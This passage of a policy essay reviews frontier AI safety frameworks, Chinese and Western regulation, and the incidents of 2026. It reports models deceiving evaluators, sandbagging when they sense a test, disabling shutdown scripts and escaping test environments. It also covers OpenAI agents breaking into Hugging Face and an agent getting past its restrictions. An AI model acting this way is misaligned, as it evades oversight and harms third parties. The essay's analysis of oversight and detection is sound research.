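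*Open Problems* helps to separate the faults that developers could correct now from those that need research. It classifies the uneven use of acceptance criteria as a failure of implementation, but attributes the difficulty of inferring real-world effects from tests to a lack of scientific consensus. A company could fix the uneven criteria by writing a better document, but even a perfectly written framework would depend on tests that nobody fully knows how to interpret. Some of the paper's co-authors work at Concordia AI, which helped produce the Shanghai framework, although the paper notes that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every point.

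### The Shanghai framework by the same criteria

The Shanghai framework probably handles context well. *Open Problems* criticises capability thresholds for neglecting outside factors such as the range of attackers, and the Oxford researchers want developers to consider how people will use a model. E-T-C analysis takes both into account. A developer using it would have to ask whether attackers succeed 1% or 0.1% of the time, which a test of the model alone can't reveal.

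The framework would do worse if judged on whether its thresholds are quantified. Its red line on "lowering barriers" to biological agents sets no limit on probability or deaths, and the benchmarks named alongside it don't by themselves show how much a model with a given score would lower those barriers.

Raman and colleagues want thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. The Shanghai lines don't clearly meet this standard, because two careful developers could interpret "lowering barriers" differently.

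The framework also has to account for the total risk across domains. Suppose a developer sets a limit of one disaster in 1,000 years for each of the five domains with red lines. A model that only just meets every limit could cause a disaster about once in 200 years. *Open Problems* found that company frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time and leave the total implicit or ignore it. If a model is in the yellow zone in all five domains, a developer without numbers can't add up the risks to see whether the total is too high.

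None of this proves that the Shanghai thresholds are in the wrong place. The first test report acknowledged limits in its methods that could affect the accuracy of its results, and a developer that adopts the framework still has to decide how to handle that uncertainty.

### When the tests themselves weaken

In 2025 and 2026, developers also had more reason to doubt the test scores, because models reached the top of some scales and more models could tell when they were being tested.

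An easy test is most useful when a model fails it, because a model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses is unlikely to guide a novice through making one. Once models pass, the developer loses that reassurance but still has no proof that they are dangerous. It can replace the test, as Liu and colleagues did when they adopted newer benchmarks in February 2026, but better models will eventually pass the new one too. Or it can run a realistic study with qualified people, which *Open Problems* describes as slow, costly and sometimes a security risk. The developer may have a newer model by the time the study is finished.

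Test recognition is more worrying, because it could make a dangerous model look safe. Raman and colleagues describe a model that hides its knowledge of weapons from evaluators, passes their tests, and then helps a terrorist after release. They consider any model an intolerable risk if it can substantially and persistently deceive evaluators about its abilities or safety. Researchers can't yet detect such deception reliably, so Raman and colleagues suggest testing whether a model can tell a test from real use, an ability the deception requires.

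A model that guesses will be right about half the time. Raman and colleagues propose that if a model is right at least 60% of the time, its developer should stop scaling it up and distrust many of its other results, unless there is strong evidence that the model is aligned (reliably pursues the goals its developers intended). The test must be long for this to work, because a guessing model has about a 25% chance of getting at least 12 out of 20 right, but only about a 3% chance of getting at least 60 out of 100 right.

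The 60% limit could stop a harmless model, because a model that recognises a test may still behave normally in it. The limit could also miss a dangerous model, because, as Raman and colleagues concede, a deceptive model might answer these questions at random and score 50% however much it understood. They call the 60% limit preliminary and are much more confident in the general principle.

Developers have other ways to check. Researchers have given a model a private "scratchpad" for its reasoning and found deceptive plans in it, though a more capable model might guess that somebody reads the scratchpad. Others compare a model's output with its internal representation of the same sentence, to catch statements it represents as false. Raman and colleagues consider this method promising but immature. A developer can also train a copy of the model to do the dangerous task as well as possible, as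 OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A model can't defeat this check just by noticing that it is being tested, but an advanced one might resist the training.

### Margins and precaution

A capability threshold can be defended even if the tests are inaccurate, as long as it is set low enough to allow for error. The EU Code of Practice requires a safety margin that covers later improvements in the model, weaknesses in the tests and the failure of safeguards. *Open Problems* reports that developers often leave out this margin. In the Shanghai framework, the distance between the yellow and red lines can serve as a margin if the developer makes it wide enough.

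The right width for a safety margin depends on how far tests can underestimate a model's ability. If testers may miss up to a third of it, a model that scores 54 could have a true level of 81, so a developer concerned about a true level of 80 should act when a model scores about 53. A margin can cover ordinary errors but not deliberate underperformance, because a model that fails on purpose can score arbitrarily low. A developer therefore needs separate evidence that the model isn't deliberately underperforming before relying on a margin.

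Developers can also classify a model by what they can't rule out. In biology and chemistry, Shanghai AI Lab's testers did this for most models. At the yellow line, this is sensible and fairly cheap. A developer that places a harmless model above the line pays for some unnecessary filters and identity checks, whereas placing a dangerous model below it could contribute to an epidemic.

At the red line, precaution means suspending a valuable model that may not have crossed it. The tests are just as uncertain there, but the developer has a much stronger reason to interpret them favourably. It could guard against this by deciding in advance how much doubt justifies suspension, for example by suspending a model whenever the upper end of its study's range is over the limit.

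If developers place every new model in the yellow zone as a precaution, the yellow line no longer distinguishes between models, and safety depends mainly on whether the safeguards work. Safeguards are easier to test than the danger itself, because testers can attack a filter thousands of times without hurting anyone. Yet in SaferAI's review, no company scored above 25% for proving that its safeguards against misuse were strong enough.

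## What makes a developer keep to its framework?

A developer keeps to its framework mainly by choice. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published rules, and the European Union can fine one that fails to manage severe risks, but the Shanghai framework has no legal force. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work for weeks, mostly because something had already gone wrong. Only one response was clearly tied to a threshold.

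### Promises in China

Z.AI, which co-wrote the open-weight companion, is the closest thing the Shanghai framework has to a corporate adopter. But the companion only makes recommendations to developers in general, so Z.AI would break no promise if it released its next model without checking it against any yellow line.

Shanghai AI Lab can't force other companies to take part either. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of essays on that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), found little public evidence that the Lab has legal authority to test models from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek before release, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve a model. If the Lab put a rival's model in the red zone, the rival could apparently release it anyway. The rival might also object, with some reason, that the Lab develops models of its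 own.

More Chinese companies have signed a separate set of promises. On 24 December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Z.AI (then usually called Zhipu), endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The signatories promised to set up processes for identifying and reducing risks throughout development. In particular, they agreed to:

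- pay for dedicated safety teams
- test their models rigorously, for example by red-teaming
- protect their data
- secure their software and hardware
- be more transparent and allow outside oversight
- do research on frontier safety, especially for agents and robots

The Seoul commitments, which three Chinese companies had signed, put more emphasis on defining thresholds than the December commitments do. Suppose a company's safety team finds that a new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The December commitments require the company to have a process for reducing the risk, but they don't specify a test result that would oblige it to hold the model back.

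The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which works closely with the Alliance, followed up by asking the companies to describe their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as examples. Concordia AI took this as a sign of serious intent, though the commitments had no binding enforcement.

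Companies restated the commitments in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was missing from this second round. Its absence shows that even one of China's best-known developers could stay out, though it doesn't cancel DeepSeek's first promise.

The Academy also tests models. It invited companies to register for its first safety assessments of 2026, according to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. The assessments are useful for companies that want an outside opinion, but if registration is optional, a company that expects a bad result can choose not to register.

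Some developers are doing more about safety without publishing a framework. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 on ByteDance's new safety department and on limits on cyber offence in Kimi, Moonshot's family of models. But Alvin Wang Graylin, who spoke to people at Chinese laboratories during the Shanghai conference, concluded that the laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with government rules. If he is right, what the regulator asks for will affect their behaviour more than any voluntary framework.

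### What the standards committee asks for

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, data and AI, guided the cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, in writing the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. The government issued it in Jinan on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026).

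The document covers nearly everything that can go wrong with AI, including false answers, biased data and interrupted chip supplies. Catastrophic risks take up only part of it, but that part is quite specific. TC260 warns that models may obtain permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive their testers, hide their abilities and refuse users' instructions. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, and of others that deliberately did worse after noticing they were being tested. It also describes models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. This last example closely resembles the break-in at Hugging Face two months earlier, though TC260 doesn't name a company.

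TC260 objects that the makers of closed models design the safety mechanisms on their own, so outsiders have trouble auditing them. It also worries that others can remove the safeguards from open models and that no fix reaches every copy, which is also the main concern of Tse and colleagues.

The first appendix sets out principles for grading risks. The main text names three criteria: the setting in which people use the AI, its level of intelligence, and the scale of use. Safety measures are supposed to match the grade. Version 2.0, published in 2025, used the same criteria and had five levels, from "low" to "extremely serious", according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

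Of these criteria, the setting corresponds roughly to the deployment environment in E-T-C analysis and the level of intelligence to the enabling capability, but none corresponds to the threat source. This could matter a great deal for a frontier developer. Suppose one agent books hospital appointments for 50 million people, while a second model, which can help design a pathogen, is available to only ten researchers. The booking agent would score high on scale and probably on setting. The second model would score high only on intelligence, even though someone who stole it could do far more harm. The grading therefore works for catastrophic risks only if a dangerous ability can raise the grade by itself.

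The second appendix is a framework for managing the risks of agents. It takes up nine pages in the Chinese text, three times as many as the appendix on grading. TC260's preface gives a good reason for this attention, which is that AI is moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

The main text divides the risks of agents into four groups. For an agent that pays a company's invoices, identity and permissions risks include a thief stealing the agent's credentials or the company giving it more authority than it needs. Reasoning and planning risks include the agent misunderstanding which invoices to pay or an attacker replacing its goal. A tool risk is that the accounting software it calls returns falsified data. A memory risk is that somebody plants a false bank account number in its stored notes, and the agent would then use that number every month.

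These are mostly problems of access and control, so an ordinary company can address them without knowing how the underlying model works. For example, it can limit the size of each payment or have a person approve new bank accounts. The Shanghai framework is more useful for deciding whether a developer should release the underlying model.

Like its predecessors, version 3.0 is guidance. Its purpose, according to its preface, is to build consensus on how to prevent and govern AI risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, wrote that version 2.0 was "not a binding regulatory document" but might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* adds that the Cyberspace Administration had not rushed to issue new binding laws after its rules on generative AI, and was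 using TC260's annual updates to keep its influence. A Chinese developer may thus have a commercial reason to follow the guidance early, because rebuilding a product after a standard becomes compulsory usually costs more.

### From guidance to compulsory standards for agents

China's national standards are either guidance documents (GB/Z), recommended standards (GB/T) or mandatory standards (GB). In May 2026, the authorities presented a seven-part GB/Z series on how AI agents from different makers should work together. It covers how to register an agent, check its identity, and suspend or revoke that identity. The Russian technology site iXBT notes in *Китай создал национальный стандарт для ИИ-агентов с идентификацией и контролем доступа* (2026) that the series consists of recommendations.

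Revoking an agent's identity could be a valuable emergency measure, because other systems that follow the standard would then reject it. Revocation wouldn't stop an agent that had copied itself to a machine that doesn't follow the standard, or one that attacked a system without requesting access.

China plans to make some standards for AI agents compulsory. On 8 May 2026, three government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration, issued guidelines on agents, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* says that agents in high-risk sectors, such as healthcare and public safety, will have to meet mandatory standards, be filed with the government and be subject to recall. Low-risk sectors will regulate themselves. The guidelines also require human oversight and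 leave the final decision to users.

A regulator could enforce a mandatory standard, unlike the Shanghai framework or TC260's. Whether the standard would help prevent catastrophes depends on how its drafters divide up the sectors. An agent sold to help people shop might be built on a model that is very good at hacking. If the drafters looked only at the product's sector, they could leave this agent to self-regulation while imposing strict rules on a much weaker agent that files hospital records.

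Existing Chinese law doesn't fill this gap. The revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but creates no new binding obligations for AI developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. But TC260 can react quickly to specific problems. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that when the open-source agent OpenClaw prompted a series of security warnings in 2026, the committee drafted a practice guide on deploying it safely, from installation to removal.

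### How seriously do Chinese regulators take catastrophic risk?

Graylin and Paul Triolo attended the same conference in July 2026 and wrote for the same publication, but came to different conclusions. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He found little attention to misuse involving biological or chemical weapons. The laboratories largely left loss of control out of their priorities, though some safety institutions were paying more attention to it.

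Triolo saw a "major evolution" since the previous year. He agrees that the Chinese word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, has more often referred to public safety and social stability, but he thinks this is beginning to change. He points to a growing network of laboratories, research institutes and standards bodies that test frontier models.

Triolo and Graylin disagree partly because they are describing different people. Triolo's best evidence concerns researchers such as those at Shanghai AI Lab, while Graylin mostly describes regulators and companies. The researchers could be very worried about an AI-assisted epidemic while the officials who approve products are still checking for politically sensitive answers.

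President Xi Jinping mentioned "loss of control" in his speech opening the conference. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' reactions, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. She doubts that it shows concern about alignment as safety researchers understand it, because Chinese policy uses "control" in several senses, including political control. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects practical consequences, probably more capability testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may release. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group attributes the new emphasis partly to the progress of Chinese models, because officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern when China was far behind.

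The published documents also differ on how seriously Chinese institutions take severe AI risks. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that in late 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but gave it medium-to-low priority, because it considered loss of control unlikely in the near term. CNA wrote in September 2026 that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Yet the same month Concordia AI reported that the AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the combination of AI with biology, and TC260 published its warnings about models that deceive testers.

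On this evidence, Chinese regulators take catastrophic risk more seriously than they did in 2025, at least in their official statements. Graylin's account is probably still the better guide to what a company has to do before launching a product, because neither Xi's speech nor TC260's guidance requires a particular test.

In October 2026, the Chinese ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed binding export controls on 23 AI technologies, which would prohibit the generation of malicious code and restrict the discovery of software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Concordia AI judged that the proposal was "not the end of open weight". The proposal shows that the government is prepared to restrict a dangerous ability by law. But governments also use export controls to keep valuable technology at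 home, so the proposal is weaker evidence of concern about catastrophes than a ban on releasing models with that ability inside China would be.

*Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, an article in the American AI policy newsletter Transformer, predicts that China will grow more cautious once its models become dangerous, because powerful hacking models that anyone can download would threaten China too. This is plausible, but the rules would then arrive at about the same time as the dangerous models.

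### What the law requires in Europe and America

Lawmakers elsewhere have begun to turn voluntary frameworks into legal duties. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, emerging legislation increasingly treats these frameworks as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
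|---|---|---|---|
| Must a framework exist? | Yes, for companies that sign the Code | Yes | Yes |
| Must the company publish it? | A summary, where this helps to reduce risk | Yes | Yes |
| Must the company follow it? | Yes, for signatories | Yes | Yes |
| Must outsiders audit it? | No, but outside experts must test some models | No | No |
| Start date | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
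| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Act doesn't require them to write a framework, but the Code, which is voluntary, does. A company that refuses to sign the Code, as Meta did in July 2025, must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signatories must give the European Commission's AI Office their full framework, even if the public sees only a summary.

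SB 53 applies its framework rules to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it decides on mitigations and whether it uses outside assessors. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This requirement is close to a public log of amendments, which would make it easier to notice when a company quietly weakens its framework. But the law still allows companies to weaken their frameworks. A company could drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, if it published the change and its reasons.

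Writing a framework is easier than keeping to it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), based mainly on the EU Code, contains sample wording and blanks to fill in, and anyone may copy it. This helps a small developer that has never written a framework, but it also means that a well-organised framework is little evidence that anybody at the company uses it.

Penalizing companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to write vaguer ones. Suppose one company writes that it won't release a model that refuses fewer than 80% of dangerous biology requests, and a second writes that it will release only models with acceptable risk. Both then release a model that refuses 70%. The first has broken its rule and risks a fine, while the second can say that it found the risk acceptable. Legislators could prevent such vagueness by setting a few minimum thresholds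 themselves, but nobody yet has good enough evidence about where to set them.

The size of the fines matters too. In an invented example, a company with $40 billion in annual revenue would earn an extra $200 million by releasing a model a month early, without the safeguards it promised. California would fine it at most $1 million for a single violation, so it would still gain at least $199 million after the fine, even if it were certain to be caught. The maximum European fine would be $1.2 billion, which would deter a company that cared only about profit if it thought the chance of paying the full amount was greater than one in six. California's law probably deters companies more through embarrassment than through fines, since a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could drive away customers and staff.

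Someone also has to discover the violation. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers and requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's limit is 72 hours. These rules are good at revealing accidents but less good at revealing skipped tests, because skipping a test may have no visible effect.

### The record of 2026

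In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to respond to several serious incidents and to one very capable new model. The dates below come from the companies' announcements, except the date of the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, which comes from a Reuters report citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents probably carried out the break-in at Hugging Face |
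| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organisations during tests |
| 7 August | OpenAI says it can't rule out that GPT-6 Astra has reached its Critical level for hacking |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training and a rewrite of its framework |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports that it has stopped some tests and paused some training |
| 1 September | OpenAI classifies Astra as Critical |
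| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing Astra |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses more work on its most capable models and reportedly shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |

The break-in at Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* describes it as models breaking out of containment during internal evaluations. No threshold in OpenAI's framework triggered an alert. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

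Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework left a gap here because, below the Critical level, it requires safeguards against misuse only before release, not during development. Its rules are designed mainly to stop customers from misusing a model and thieves from stealing it. In this case the harm came from a test, which is how a developer is supposed to find out whether a model is dangerous.

The incident therefore prompted OpenAI's response. OpenAI later published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their own investigations. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Version 2 leaves most outside review to OpenAI's discretion, so the public has this unusually detailed account partly because the company cooperated.

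Astra is a better example of a framework in use. On 7 August, before it was sure of Astra's classification, OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stronger controls. Version 2 requires roughly this during development at the Critical level. The concern was reasonable, since Astra completed nine of ten simulated attack scenarios in tests by Irregular, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*.

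It's hard to know whether the threshold alone would have led OpenAI to make this decision, because it came less than three weeks after the company discovered its part in the break-in. The Critical label also didn't delay the release for long. OpenAI began offering Astra two days after the classification, with the most powerful hacking abilities limited to a small group of testers and a public version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

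Releasing a Critical model can be consistent with the framework if the safeguards are good enough. But OpenAI judged its most dangerous model to date while it was rewriting the framework, a revision it had announced two weeks earlier.

The pause announced on 18 August covered reinforcement learning intended to prepare models for deployment, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI cited both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra when it explained its plans, so some of this may have followed from the framework. But the same events led OpenAI to conclude that it should replace the framework.

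The September pause is harder to connect to a threshold. With some exceptions, OpenAI stopped training, testing and running its most capable models with tools after an agent in training got past its restrictions. Press reports disagree about which incident prompted the decision. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and only OpenAI can judge whether it has met that condition.

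OpenAI reportedly shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This problem doesn't clearly belong to any of the three Tracked Categories in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI deserves credit for holding the model back, but no threshold seems to have required it to. Less careful managers could have released the model under the same framework.

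Anthropic's breaches also occurred during tests, which dated back to April and which the company had misconfigured. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Its policy, last revised about three weeks before the disclosure, has no hacking threshold. The closest threshold, on misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, doesn't obviously cover a misconfigured test, so Anthropic, too, was mainly responding to the breaches themselves.

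These cases are too few to prove that thresholds don't work. When a threshold prevents a disaster, there is little evidence of it, and companies may have quietly changed many plans because a test result was too high. But if frameworks were the main cause of restraint, more of the pauses would probably have begun with a test result and fewer with a break-in.

### Pressure from outside

Governments have sometimes held back a model directly. In June 2026, the White House told OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6 because of concerns about hacking. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, called this the clearest sign that the United States had a licensing regime in practice, though one without defined standards for when a model is safe to release. During the preview, the government approved access customer by customer. This was more forceful than anything in SB 53, but a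 company can't prepare for an unwritten standard, and the next administration could ignore it.

It's also unclear who should make such decisions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts at least nine American agencies and offices involved in governing frontier AI, and finds that none is clearly responsible for testing models or for decisions about their release. An executive order of June 2026 began setting up a classified process for evaluating models' hacking abilities, but participation is voluntary. Responsibility is similarly unclear among China's institutions.

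Competitors could also check each other. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #82*, report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier that year to stress-test each other's public models. Each company has the skill to find the other's mistakes and a commercial reason to search thoroughly. But a test of public models would have come too late for the incidents of that summer, which happened inside the companies or during their own evaluations.

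Proposals in Congress and California would go further. The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would let the federal government suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Trahan released an updated version in November that adds a category for the risks of AI systems that improve themselves, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). California's new proposals, from the same month, include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI laboratories.

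The monitors address a weakness that higher fines can't. Under SB 53, the state depends mostly on the company, its employees or a victim to reveal that something has gone wrong. An independent monitor with access to the test results could notice that a model had crossed a threshold while the company was still deciding how to classify the result. The monitor would need to understand the tests, have no hope of a job at the company, and be able to report to someone with the power to stop the release.
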